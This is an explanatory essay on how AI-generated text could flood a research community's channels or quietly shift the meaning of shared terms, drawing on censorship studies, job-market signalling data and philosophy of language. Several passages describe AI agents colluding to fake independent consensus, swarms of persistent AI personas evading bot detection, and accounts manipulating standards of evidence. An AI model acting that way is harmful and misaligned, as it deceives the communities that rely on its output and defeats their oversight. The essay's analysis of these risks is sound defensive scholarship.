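# Epistemic security of communities against AI systems that flood or redefine shared concepts

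## What a community's shared knowledge depends on

Epistemic security is the protection of a group's ability to gather, judge and share knowledge and to act on it. Most writers on the subject have whole countries in mind, with examples such as a public deciding whether to take a vaccine, or depositors who hear that their bank is failing. The idea also applies to smaller communities, meaning groups that build knowledge together through shared sources, terms and norms of argument. Examples include a research field, an internet forum on a hard subject and the volunteer editors of an encyclopedia. Capable AI systems could bury such a community's sources under machine-written text. They could also change what its words apply to while the words stay in use.

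The term "epistemic security" came into wider use through *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a 2020 Alan Turing Institute report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. They call a society epistemically secure if it "reliably averts threats" to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. They name four weak points. Malicious and careless people can interfere with these processes more easily than in the past, there is too much information for people's limited attention, insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them, and new technologies make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

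Later definitions also concern processes rather than particular beliefs. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) defines epistemic security as the resilience of a society's knowledge systems to interference. Seger argues that it deserves priority even if it is not in a dire state and threats to it grow little, because the level a society needs to handle its crises keeps rising. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, January 2026) defines it as a society's collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information. Under all these definitions, a group can be epistemically secure and still be wrong about something, provided it has working means of finding out.

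What counts as a failure of epistemic security differs between a country and a community. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, recalls that in 2019 false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. In that case the public needed one plain fact quickly. A research field needs its members to keep understanding and correcting one another for decades, on matters that outsiders cannot check. Unlike the public, they have no specialists to rely on but each other, and there may be few of them. The Turing report's warning about insular groups still applies, because the shorthand and mutual trust that let specialists work fast can also help them ignore a critic. Protecting a community's ability to reason therefore cannot mean shielding its conclusions from criticism.

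### What members rely on

In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argues that specialists understand one another so easily and agree so often partly because they have absorbed the same literature and drawn similar lessons from it. To do this, they need channels through which to find that material. Kuhn suggests identifying a young specialty of perhaps a hundred people, before it becomes famous, by looking at its summer institutes, its distribution lists for unpublished papers, its informal contacts and who cites whom. A present-day list would add forums, search engines and AI assistants.

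A channel also carries signs that somebody has vouched for the material. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes public assertions as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. Testimony is an assertion that a person stands behind and can answer questions about. A chemist who takes a figure from a review article trusts its writer, who trusted a laboratory and a journal's referees, and hardly anyone checks the whole chain.

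Nobody has time to check every claim. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes in context. The complaint is much older. The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), an article by one of the Turing report's authors, quotes a Dominican scholar lamenting the multitude of books in 1255. The article also describes how people save time. They more readily believe a person whom many others believe, and more readily still a member of their own community. In a community that works in writing, recognising a fellow member depends on membership markers, which are features of style, vocabulary or reference that readers take as a sign of a competent insider. Trusting fellow members saves a great deal of checking, as long as outsiders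 find the markers hard to imitate.

Members also need their words and symbols to mean the same thing from one speaker to the next. A formalism, a system of symbols with stated rules such as a mathematical notation or a logic, looks like the safest case. Kuhn thought it less safe than it looks. Physicists all accept f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration, but what they share in accepting it is at first only a readiness to write the symbols down and manipulate them. To use the law, a physicist has to find the version that suits the problem. For a falling body it becomes

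mg = m d²s/dt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

where θ is the angle of the string and l its length. No rule of algebra picks out the right version for a new problem. Physics students regularly report, Kuhn notes, that they understood a chapter perfectly and then could not do the exercises at the end, almost always because they could not set up the equations.

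According to Kuhn, students learn to solve a new problem by seeing it as like one they have already solved. Students entering a specialty work through nearly the same set of problems, such as the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and Kepler's ellipses. They meet these examples in canonical texts, the writings that a community expects its members to know and argue from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn counted great books such as Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's treatise on chemistry as paradigms because they contain the laws together with their application to important problems.

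Kuhn illustrates this kind of learning with a small boy, Johnny, at the zoo. His father points to a swan and names it. Johnny then calls a goose a swan, and his father corrects him. After a few more rounds, Johnny can sort swans, geese and ducks as well as his father can, though he still could not define a swan. If specialists learn their terms in a similar way, a term's meaning depends largely on the examples used to teach it, and whoever supplies those examples has some power over what the next generation will mean by the term. Kuhn concedes that his argument does not prove that explicit rules could not serve the same purpose. Pure mathematics may depend on examples less than physics does because, as Kuhn says, an expression in mathematics enters a problem in one fixed form or in a form that reduces to it.

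### How a language model learns from the archive

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, learns from examples as well, though without anyone pointing at the swans. At its core is a long calculation with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. The calculation takes in a passage and gives out a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers run it over text that already exists. At each position a training program checks what probability the model gave to the word that really followed, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this word would score higher next time. In symbols, training lowers the average of

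−log p(next word | preceding words)

over the whole body of text. Nobody enters facts or definitions by hand. But a model that predicts well has to capture a good deal of what the text is about, and Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that models come out of this stage with a vast amount of information about the world in their parameters, which users can draw out by asking questions. Developers then train the model further, on sample answers and by rewarding preferred responses.

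A community's public archive can be part of a model's training text. The model learns the field's vocabulary, citation habits and stock arguments from it, much as a newcomer does from reading old threads. But the training text also includes writing from outside the field, so when a specialty uses a word strictly and the public uses it loosely, the specialty's own texts may supply only a small share of the examples. A small share does not by itself make the model misuse the term, because the surrounding words often show which sense is meant. An AI system can also use the archive when it looks up documents while composing an answer.

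Many AI systems now work as agents, which means they carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching the web, comparing sources and writing up the result, with little human input. As of late 2026, agents work alone or in large teams. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research cite an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles, and they point to entire encyclopedias that people are now creating with language models. Developers are also building AI scientists, peer reviewers and tutors to do the work through which a community produces, checks and passes on knowledge.

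### Flooding and redefinition

Flooding means adding so much material to a channel that its readers no longer find or check what they need. Suppose a specialty of a hundred people shares a mailing list for new manuscripts, and twenty arrive each month. If two thousand competently written manuscripts arrive instead, the original twenty are still on the list, but hardly anyone reads them. This leads to crowding out, in which readers turn to human sources less and the people who wrote them leave or stop writing. This can happen even if none of the two thousand manuscripts contains a false sentence. In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a dissertation on how states may defend against hostile information campaigns, Buzzell (2023) makes the related point that falsehood alone does not explain why people object to propaganda.

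Redefinition changes what a shared term or symbol applies to, while the word and its standing stay the same. Kuhn illustrates this with Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is the current through a wire, V the voltage across it and R the wire's resistance. One physicist defines resistance as voltage divided by current. Another defines it as whatever a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument for measuring resistance, shows. Their values agree in all past work. Then an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone has used before and finds that the ratio of voltage to current gradually changes. The physicist with the bridge concludes that Ohm's law fails at high voltage. The other, for whom the law is true by definition, concludes that resistance varies with voltage, and the two go on to run different experiments.

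Kuhn devised the example to show that a community's past practice does not determine which rule it follows. It also illustrates how a field could shift from one meaning to the other without changing a symbol in its textbooks, and nobody would have reason to notice until an odd measurement came in. This makes redefinition much harder to observe than flooding. A moderator can detect flooding by counting submissions, but a changed meaning shows up only in how people apply the word to new cases.

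Flooding may also cause redefinition. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that large-scale text generation can induce semantic drift, a gradual change in a term's meaning whether or not anyone intends it. Kuhn's example of the boy at the zoo suggests one way this could happen. Once machines produce most of the uses of a term that a newcomer meets, the newcomer learns the term from those uses. Active fields revise their terms all the time, often for the better, but drift does harm when members don't know it has happened and believe that they still agree, or still disagree, about the same thing.

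### Who or what does the damage

Seger and colleagues divide those who harm shared knowledge into adversaries, who mislead on purpose, and blunderers, who spread false or poorly supported claims by accident or with good intentions. The article in The Star gives the example of a blunderer who researches vaccines and whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview sets off a campaign against vaccination. An AI system that pursues its own ends would fit neither description.

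A deliberate attacker on a community might be a company that wants a product's risks forgotten, or a faction of the community's own members. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that such attackers exploit the commitments that make assertions trustworthy in ordinary conditions, and that the usual talk of echo chambers and spreading misinformation misses this. For example, a footnote to a paper that does not support the claim is effective because writers who add a footnote normally commit to the source supporting what they say.

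An AI system with its own goals could use the same methods with no person behind them. Marchal and colleagues describe how agents might collude to produce several seemingly independent sources, creating a false consensus. They also describe how agents might make a false belief appear true, for example by executing trades that bear out a mistaken market forecast.

A community's shared knowledge can also be damaged without anyone intending harm. If a thousand researchers each ask the same assistant to tidy a paragraph, they may standardise their field's vocabulary without meaning to. Marchal and colleagues worry that if most people rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, their ways of framing problems and weighing evidence will converge. Errors can also spread unintentionally. In one of their scenarios, an agent assigned to report on market sentiment picks up a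 fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it, and other AI systems then spread the report further, though each system is doing roughly what somebody asked of it.

A defence that works against one of these causes may do nothing about another. Seger and colleagues recommend making it harder to spread unsupported or fabricated claims. That should hurt an attacker who depends on volume, but it would not affect the researchers who use AI to tidy their paragraphs, because they make no false claims and have a good reason to use the tool. Buzzell, who compares bad information to pollution, would rather treat root causes than filter and remove content afterwards, even if this means interfering more with the systems people use.

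### What remains in dispute

People can accept all of this and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Some think machine text has already displaced human sources that members used, while others think it has mostly accumulated where few members look. People have also long disagreed about how gullible readers are. If readers are hard to mislead, planted text matters less, unless it reaches them through an AI assistant whose answers a handful of planted sources can change.

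Evidence that AI use changes which words a community favours does not show that it changes what those words apply to. Formal languages may not prevent changes in meaning. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, which rules out loose usage, but it might not distinguish two readings of Ohm's law that share the same algebra. Deep knowledge of the canonical texts might protect members who have it, or it might protect nobody once an LLM has trained on the same texts and can cite them fluently. Communities are already choosing between keeping machine text out, through rules, detectors and identity checks, and letting it in while they look for ways to keep their shared meanings fixed.

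## The view that a community can be drowned in machine text

The view that machine text could drown a community builds on the experience of governments, which learned to bury inconvenient information under other text well before language models existed. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who studies censorship in China, distinguishes three methods. A government can punish people for what they say (fear), make information harder to reach, for instance by slowing a website or pushing a page down the search results (friction), or leave the information in place and bury it under other material (flooding). *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) describes this kind of censorship as a tax on information, not a ban. Anyone determined enough can still find the information, but most people don't. Roberts explains in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018) that internet users are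 mostly impatient, so making one thing slightly easier to reach than another can have a big effect on what they read.

Flooding is also hard to notice. Roberts points out in the same interview that when people can see censorship, they learn that there is something worth finding. When China blocked Instagram, many people who had never bothered to get around the national firewall did so. A stream of dull posts doesn't provoke that reaction. Roberts thinks governments are relatively more likely to use flooding in democracies, where laws protecting speech limit the use of fear and friction but leave people free to publish as much as they like. An open forum is in much the same position because it exists to let people add to it.

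### What a flood looks like

The best measurements of a flooding operation come from *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017). It uses emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. In them, local officials claimed credit for social media posts they had written on instruction while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call such writers the 50-cent party, after the fee they supposedly earn per post, but King and colleagues found no sign of a fee and traced nearly all the posts to government offices.

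The archive yielded 43,757 posts. In a random sample of 200, the writers never argued with the government's critics, although journalists and most scholars had assumed that they did. About 80% of the posts in the archive were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and they came in bursts. On the day of riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district office reported by eight in the evening that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

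King and colleagues looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and again found mostly cheerleading and very little argument. To check that they had picked the right accounts, they sent the owners a friendly message asking whether they had experience of this kind of work. Of those who answered, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known writers from the leak and 19% of a comparison group. They estimate that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts a year, assuming that other places post at about the same rate per internet user as Zhanggong. They could not measure how far the posts distracted anyone, so the study is much stronger evidence that governments try this tactic than that it works.

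Only one in 178 posts on commercial sites was of this kind, which is hardly a flood, so if the posts distracted people, they did it through timing. A specialist community would be harder to target this way, because moderators of a mathematics forum would delete praise for revolutionary martyrs at once. To get past them, the posts would have to be on topic and sound competent. Producing enough of those used to require many competent people willing to do the work, and Zhanggong's officials wrote every post by hand.

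Even a small amount of machine text can dominate a topic if little else has been written about it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd use the term "data voids" for search terms with few or no relevant pages, where a handful of new pages can dominate what a searcher finds. Twenty machine-written pages would be lost among the many about climate change, but they would make up four-fifths of everything written about a new technical term that had only five good pages. Research communities coin such terms all the time, and newcomers search for them, as do the AI assistants that newcomers ask.

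### What volume does to screening

Take a forum that receives 40 good posts and 10 bad ones a week. Its moderators approve 95% of the good posts and, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones. They therefore publish 38 good posts and 1 bad one, and readers can trust nearly everything on the site. Now let the bad posts rise to 1,000 while the moderators stay exactly as good at their job. They publish the same 38 good posts along with 100 bad ones, so only 38 of 138, or 28%, are good. In general,

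share of good posts = pG / (pG + qB)

where G and B are the numbers of good and bad posts that arrive, and p and q are the proportions of each that the moderators approve. Because B has grown a hundredfold, q would have to shrink a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, to bring back the old share.

The moderators are unlikely to stay as good as they were, let alone improve. At ten minutes a post, the original 50 posts took them a little over 8 hours a week. Checking 1,040 posts at that rate would take 173 hours, more than the 168 in a week. If they are volunteers who keep to their 8 hours, they have about 29 seconds for each post. They could instead spend ten minutes each on 50 posts picked at random, but about two of those would be good.

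These figures are invented, and real moderators could do better by blocking whole accounts instead of judging posts one at a time. But sound posts would add to the workload just as much as bad ones.

*Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) compares the flooding of scholarly journals to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody sends a computer so many requests that it can't serve anyone else. Such attacks work when a request takes less effort to make than to answer. In one of the blog's examples, Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human–computer interaction, took 54 seconds with an AI tool to write up an experiment that had never taken place. A conscientious referee might spend hours on the result. The blogger, who helped design the LOCKSS protocol, recommends effort balancing, which means making each request take the sender at least as much effort as it takes the recipient. The work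 of writing a paper used to provide this balance without anybody planning it.

Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, offers a general model of what happens to the people doing the checking. Singh measures their fatigue as

F = L / (A × Q)

where L is the load of synthetic or recycled material coming back into the system, A is the attention that checkers can give each item, and Q is how finely they can tell good work from bad. Above some threshold, which varies by field, Singh expects checkers to stop tracing claims to their sources and to go by fluency, format and the number of citations. On the forum, A falls from ten minutes to 29 seconds, so F rises about twentyfold even before L increases. If hurried moderators then approve 30% of the bad posts instead of 10%, good posts make up only 11% of what they publish.

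Singh also proposes a warning sign for collapse,

R = dC/dt − dV/dt

where V is the rate at which claims arrive and C is the capacity to check them. If R stays negative, claims are growing faster than checking. This is a weak alarm, because it compares rates of growth and ignores levels. A forum with many idle moderators could have a negative R for years and come to no harm. A forum that jumped to 1,000 bad posts a week and stayed there would soon have an R of zero, with its moderators still swamped. Singh analyses no data, but does specify results that would count against the model, for example if texts from separate sources in a field do not grow more alike.

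### Effort as a signal

Fluency and citations used to be a reasonable shortcut for judging a text, because they took effort to produce. Economists call this costly signalling, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market. A signal separates able people from less able ones if it is harder for the less able to send, so that only the able find it worth sending. If a forum post engaged closely with the relevant papers, its author had probably read them, because faking it would have taken nearly as long.

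Job applications are a good place to measure what happens when AI makes text easier to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short letter. The jobs date from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had an LLM score letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description, and used click records to estimate how long each letter took to write.

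Before ChatGPT, making a letter more tailored by one standard deviation (a measure of spread) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26 (the average bid was about $149). By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase in tailoring helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a letter produced a more tailored one and were likelier to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, a tailored letter no longer predicted a good result. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17, so they passed over a larger share.

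Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers in this market hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This probably overstates what had happened by 2024, when employers still valued a tailored letter more than half as much as they once had. The simulated employers lose almost nothing overall because the weaker workers they hire charge less, but forum readers get no lower price to make up for worse posts.

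Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the same AI tool arrived in April 2023. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, which employers could not tell apart from those written with it. If the same holds in a research community, members who write every word themselves will also lose credit for their care.

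In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), able people can often still signal their ability, but they may have to produce much more to do it. Suppose, in a simplified version, that being taken for a serious contributor is worth ten hours of work, and that a page of argument takes a serious author one hour and an unserious one two. An unserious author gains nothing by writing more than five pages, so a serious author can stand out by writing slightly more than that, which takes about five hours. If AI then cuts the time per page to 30 minutes for the unserious author and 24 minutes for the serious one, the unserious author can write up to 20 pages before the work outweighs the benefit. The serious author now has to write slightly more than 20, which takes about eight hours.

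Each page now takes less time to write, but proving oneself takes more time overall, and somebody has to read twenty pages where five used to be enough. As the gap between the two authors' time per page narrows, the time needed to stand out approaches ten hours, which is all that standing out is worth. At that point serious authors have little reason to try. Vaccari's model also includes evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, where able people have a bigger advantage. A talk followed by questions might serve the same purpose for a researcher, but a community can host only so many talks.

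### Departures and false agreement

Crowding out would lower the share of good posts on the imaginary forum still further. If half of its good authors leave, the moderators publish 19 good posts among 119, or 16%. If half of the rest leave too, the share drops to about 9%. Every departure makes the site less attractive to those who remain. Moderators often come from the same group as the good authors, so the screening is likely to get worse too.

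This feedback loop is plausible, but the studies of job letters do not establish it. On Freelancer.com, an application's chance of winning a job fell by more than half, which gives good workers a reason to leave. They may have stayed anyway because the site is where they find work, whereas contributors to an unpaid forum have less reason to stay.

Flooding can also mislead a community about its own opinions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives in varied tones. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar things at similar times, which is how detection systems caught them. A swarm could give a forum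 a dozen new members who write differently, post at different times and gradually arrive at the same view.

The danger comes from the weight people give to agreement. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true and sees nine members endorse it. If the nine judge independently and each is right two times out of three, every endorsement doubles the odds, so together they make the claim 512 times as likely to be true as false. If one operator who is right two times out of three runs all nine accounts, the odds are only 2 to 1. If the operator would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the endorsements provide no evidence. A reader who can't tell which case applies has to discount agreement among real members as well. Schroeder and colleagues add that people will mistake some genuine users for bots, and that some people will accuse genuine users of being bots in bad faith,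 to discredit them.

So far this view is mostly a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgement while AI produces content in volume, translates and helps maintain personas.

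A dozen fluent machine-run accounts would be a large faction in a field of a hundred specialists but negligible on a national platform. But specialists who meet at conferences would eventually notice that nobody had ever met these colleagues, whereas a forum whose members use pseudonyms has no such check.

### Following trusted names

One reply is that readers can follow the people they already trust and ignore everyone else. On the imaginary forum, a reader who subscribes to the people who wrote the 40 good posts gets those posts whether there are 10 bad ones or 1,000. The nine false endorsements also wouldn't sway a reader who counts only endorsements from members with a record.

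There is evidence that people adapt in this way. As cover letters lost their value on Freelancer.com, employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the link between these scores and replies from employers grew 22% stronger. They found no change in the total number of workers hired or jobs completed, although their data cover only the first five months after the tool arrived. This counts against the gloomier predictions, because the market kept working after one of its main signals lost much of its information.

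The shift hurts people without a record. Cui and colleagues warn that it may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation is a poor substitute for the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the letter and the price, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Many able people therefore looked no better on paper than less able ones and had relied on the letter to show the difference.

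Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that people on social media will similarly fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, and that ordinary participants will become less visible. They acknowledge that some of this could be healthy if it leads people back to accountable news organisations. A research community, however, can't rely on its established names alone for long. A field of a hundred people that loses five a year to retirement and admits nobody shrinks to fifty in ten years.

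The community would also hear less criticism from outside, which insular groups already tend to ignore. A newcomer with a correct and important objection has no record, and the objection joins the same queue as the thousand bad posts. Entry rules can give newcomers another way in, though following them takes time and means giving up some privacy. Otherwise, the newcomer needs an established member to find time to read the work and vouch for it.

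## The view that a community's concepts can be changed unnoticed

When an established member vouches for a newcomer's work, the verdict is useful only if other members understand its words the same way. Imagine a research field that calls a finding "robust" when it passes three tests, which check whether it holds under a different statistical model, with a different measure of the outcome, and without extreme data points. Other laboratories try to replicate the field's 20 robust findings and succeed with 18, so members learn that robust findings replicate 90% of the time. Then authors start calling findings robust after two tests, and some years later after one.

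| Tests a result must pass | Results called robust | Results that replicate | True replication rate | Rate members quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 90% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 90% |

The original 20 results are as reliable as before. Of the 20 added at the second stage, 10 replicate, and of the last 40, only 12 do. But members still quote the old 90%, and the error grows when they combine results. If the results are independent, someone whose argument needs five robust results to hold would put the chance at 0.9⁵, or about 59%, when it is actually 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

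The view that a community's concepts can be changed unnoticed draws on philosophers of language, most of whom wrote long before language models existed.

### Words that keep their approval

In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), reprinted in *Facts and Values*, the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguishes a word's conceptual meaning, roughly what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it carries. A persuasive definition changes what a word applies to but leaves its emotive meaning more or less the same. Speakers use such definitions, knowingly or not, to change what other people admire.

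Stevenson imagines a community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, and in time the word came to sound like praise. They began to apply it to people who had only some of these qualities, until nobody was quite sure whether a cultured person had to know about the arts. Then a man who thought reading overrated announced that the real meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. Anyone who accepted this started admiring sensitive people more and well-read people less. According to Stevenson, the earlier vagueness made the change feel natural, so hearers did not realise that someone was influencing them and had no reason to resist.

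"Robust" can be redefined in the same way because editors and funders like robust results. An author who applies the word after two tests gets the approval once given for three. The man in Stevenson's example made his redefinition easier to notice by talking about the "real" meaning. Stevenson lists "real" and "true" as common signs of a persuasive definition. The redefinition is harder to spot in his other example, in which nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", relying on a very narrow definition that they never stated.

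Not every new definition is persuasive in this sense. A scientist who only wants to mark a distinction, and doesn't care which word is used, is not using the word's emotive force. One can ask someone who wants to relax the standard for "robust" whether "passed one test" would do instead. If they insist on "robust", they probably want the approval that comes with it.

### When nobody objects

A definition can also change without anyone proposing a new one. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares conversation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, called balls. A batter who walks after three has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In conversation, by contrast, if a remark is acceptable only on some assumption, people tend to adopt the assumption as soon as someone makes the remark, provided nobody objects. Through this process,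 which Lewis calls accommodation, people who hear "Even George could win" take it for granted that George is not a leading candidate.

Standards of precision can shift in the same way. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and no one objects, the standard drops, and for the rest of the conversation "France is hexagonal" is true enough. Similarly, when a paper calls a result robust after two tests, readers can assume that two tests are enough for present purposes. An objection would prevent this, but objecting takes time, and the moderators of a flooded forum, with 29 seconds for each post, have no time to dispute the meaning of "robust".

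Lewis also observed that standards rise more smoothly than they fall. A remark that needs a lower standard may still sound slightly wrong even when everyone lets it pass, whereas a demand for more precision seems commendable even when it gets in the way. This counts against the "robust" story, in which the standard only falls, and suggests that someone who wants to do damage should raise the standard instead. Lewis discusses Peter Unger's argument that hardly anything is flat, since for almost any flat thing one can find something flatter. Similarly, a company that wanted a product's risks forgotten could have its forum accounts make rigorous-looking requests for a fourth test of each awkward finding, and then a fifth, until no finding about the product counted as robust.

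Accommodation explains how a standard shifts within one conversation, but not how the new standard carries over to the next. In *Technohybridism*, a theoretical paper on how machine-written phrasing enters human practice, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) give three signs that a phrasing has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect one another to use it, and somebody writes it into a template, rubric or style guide. In their example, teachers adopt a model's wording for feedback, reuse it across classes and put it into their marking rubrics, after which a student who writes differently may lose marks. This can happen without any of the teachers knowing that the wording came from a machine. A journal could similarly settle the meaning of "robust" by adding a box to its submission form with "at least one test" in small print.

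### Deference and slow switching

Many members of the imaginary field could not list the three tests. Putnam (1975) argues in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that this is normal. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet when he says "elm" the word still applies to elms and not to beeches, because he relies on other people who can tell them apart. In the same way, people can buy, wear and discuss gold without knowing how to test for it. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. What such a word applies to is settled by the whole community, through cooperation between experts and everyone else, and not by anything in the average speaker's mind.

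It seems to follow that the people others defer to could change what a word applies to while everyone else went on using it as before. Putnam does not draw this conclusion, and it is doubtful for some of his examples. He holds that "water" applied to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, and that people who would then have called some other liquid water would have been mistaken. Likewise, assayers who started passing brass as gold would be wrong, at least at first. But "robust" has no hidden substance behind it that could make the experts wrong. If the field's methodologists require fewer tests, more results count as robust. Much of a research community's working vocabulary, including "significant" and "peer-reviewed", depends on thresholds that people have set.

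Members who used to ask a methodologist can now ask an AI assistant. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that this adds a non-human participant to the division of linguistic labour, one whose contributions derive from that same division of labour. If an assistant tells thousands of researchers that their one-test results are robust, and they believe it, it has taken over the methodologist's role without anyone appointing it. If they treat it as a convenience and go back to the methodologist when in doubt, the old meaning of "robust" has a good chance of surviving.

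A thought experiment about slow switching, which Tyler Burge discussed in 1988, gives a reason to doubt that members would notice if their own concept of robustness changed. It builds on Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is made of a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes Oscar, who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. At first his word "water" still denotes H₂O. Over time, according to many externalists (philosophers who think that what a concept is about depends partly on a person's surroundings), it comes to denote XYZ, though nothing Oscar sees or tastes reveals the change.

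Oscar cannot notice the switch by introspection either. When he thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", his report uses the same concept as the thought it describes. The report is correct both before and after the switch, so he cannot use it to detect the change. Burge took the built-in accuracy of such reports as evidence that people do know their own thoughts. Paul Boghossian objected in 1989 that Oscar could not say a year later which liquid his earlier thoughts had been about, even though he had forgotten nothing. Boghossian concluded that Oscar had never known which liquid he was thinking about.

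Philosophers still disagree about that conclusion, and Jackman notes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that many think such switches rarely or never happen. People don't secretly travel between planets, but they do change linguistic communities, and Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, describes the case as one where a person's concepts shift unwittingly to match those of a new community. If machine text gradually changed how a field's own literature used a word, every member would be in Oscar's position without having left their community.

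Externalists also differ over what happens to the old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes replacement, in which Oscar loses the old concept, from addition, in which he keeps it and acquires a second, though he may be unable to tell the two apart. After replacement, a veteran of the field would read even old papers in the new sense. A veteran with both concepts might read those papers correctly but slip between the two senses without noticing.

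The "robust" example would cause trouble even if externalism were false. Veterans would then keep their old concept, misread new papers, and still quote 90%. They are also better placed than Oscar, because they can compare the tests described in old and new papers. Members could also pick ten robust results at random and try to replicate them. At a true rate of 50%, they should expect about five failures. If the rate were really 90%, they would see five or more failures only about once in 600 attempts, so somebody ought to become suspicious. The first step, to 70%, is easier to miss. Members should then expect three failures, but three or more would occur about 7% of the time even at the old rate, so they could mistake the result for bad luck. A field that seldom repeats its experiments might not notice the change for years.

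### Categories that mislead without a false sentence

Zack Davis (2021) argues in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a badly chosen category can mislead in the same way as a lie. His argument counts against a reply that people who notice the change might make, that nobody has done anything wrong because definitions are a matter of choice. Davis treats a category as a tool for making predictions. Someone who hears "dolphin" expects fins and a tail, and the word is useful because creatures with some of a dolphin's features usually have the rest.

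Davis judges a category by how far it reduces the expected squared error, which is the average squared difference between a guess and the truth. For a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, the best guess is 4.5 and the expected squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half the possibilities but lowers the error only to 5. Learning whether it is above or below 4.5 also rules out half, but lowers the error to 1.25. So "small" and "large" are better categories than "odd" and "even" for anyone who needs to know roughly how big the number is.

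Davis then describes a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which are red cubes without vanadium. The other machines in the factory receive only the label and must predict each object's colour, shape and vanadium content from it. Without a label, their expected squared error is 13.63. With categories that follow the natural clusters, it falls to 1.38. If the programmer gives the categories irregular boundaries that include some objects from outside the cluster, it falls only to 4.12.

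The engineer who programs the sorter might do this for money. In Davis's story, the factory pays its supplier $2 for each object labelled a blegg and $1 for each rube, and the engineer owns part of the supplier. Labelling everything a blegg would get the engineer fired, but the factory can cope with a few badly sorted objects, so the engineer can profit by stretching the category a little.

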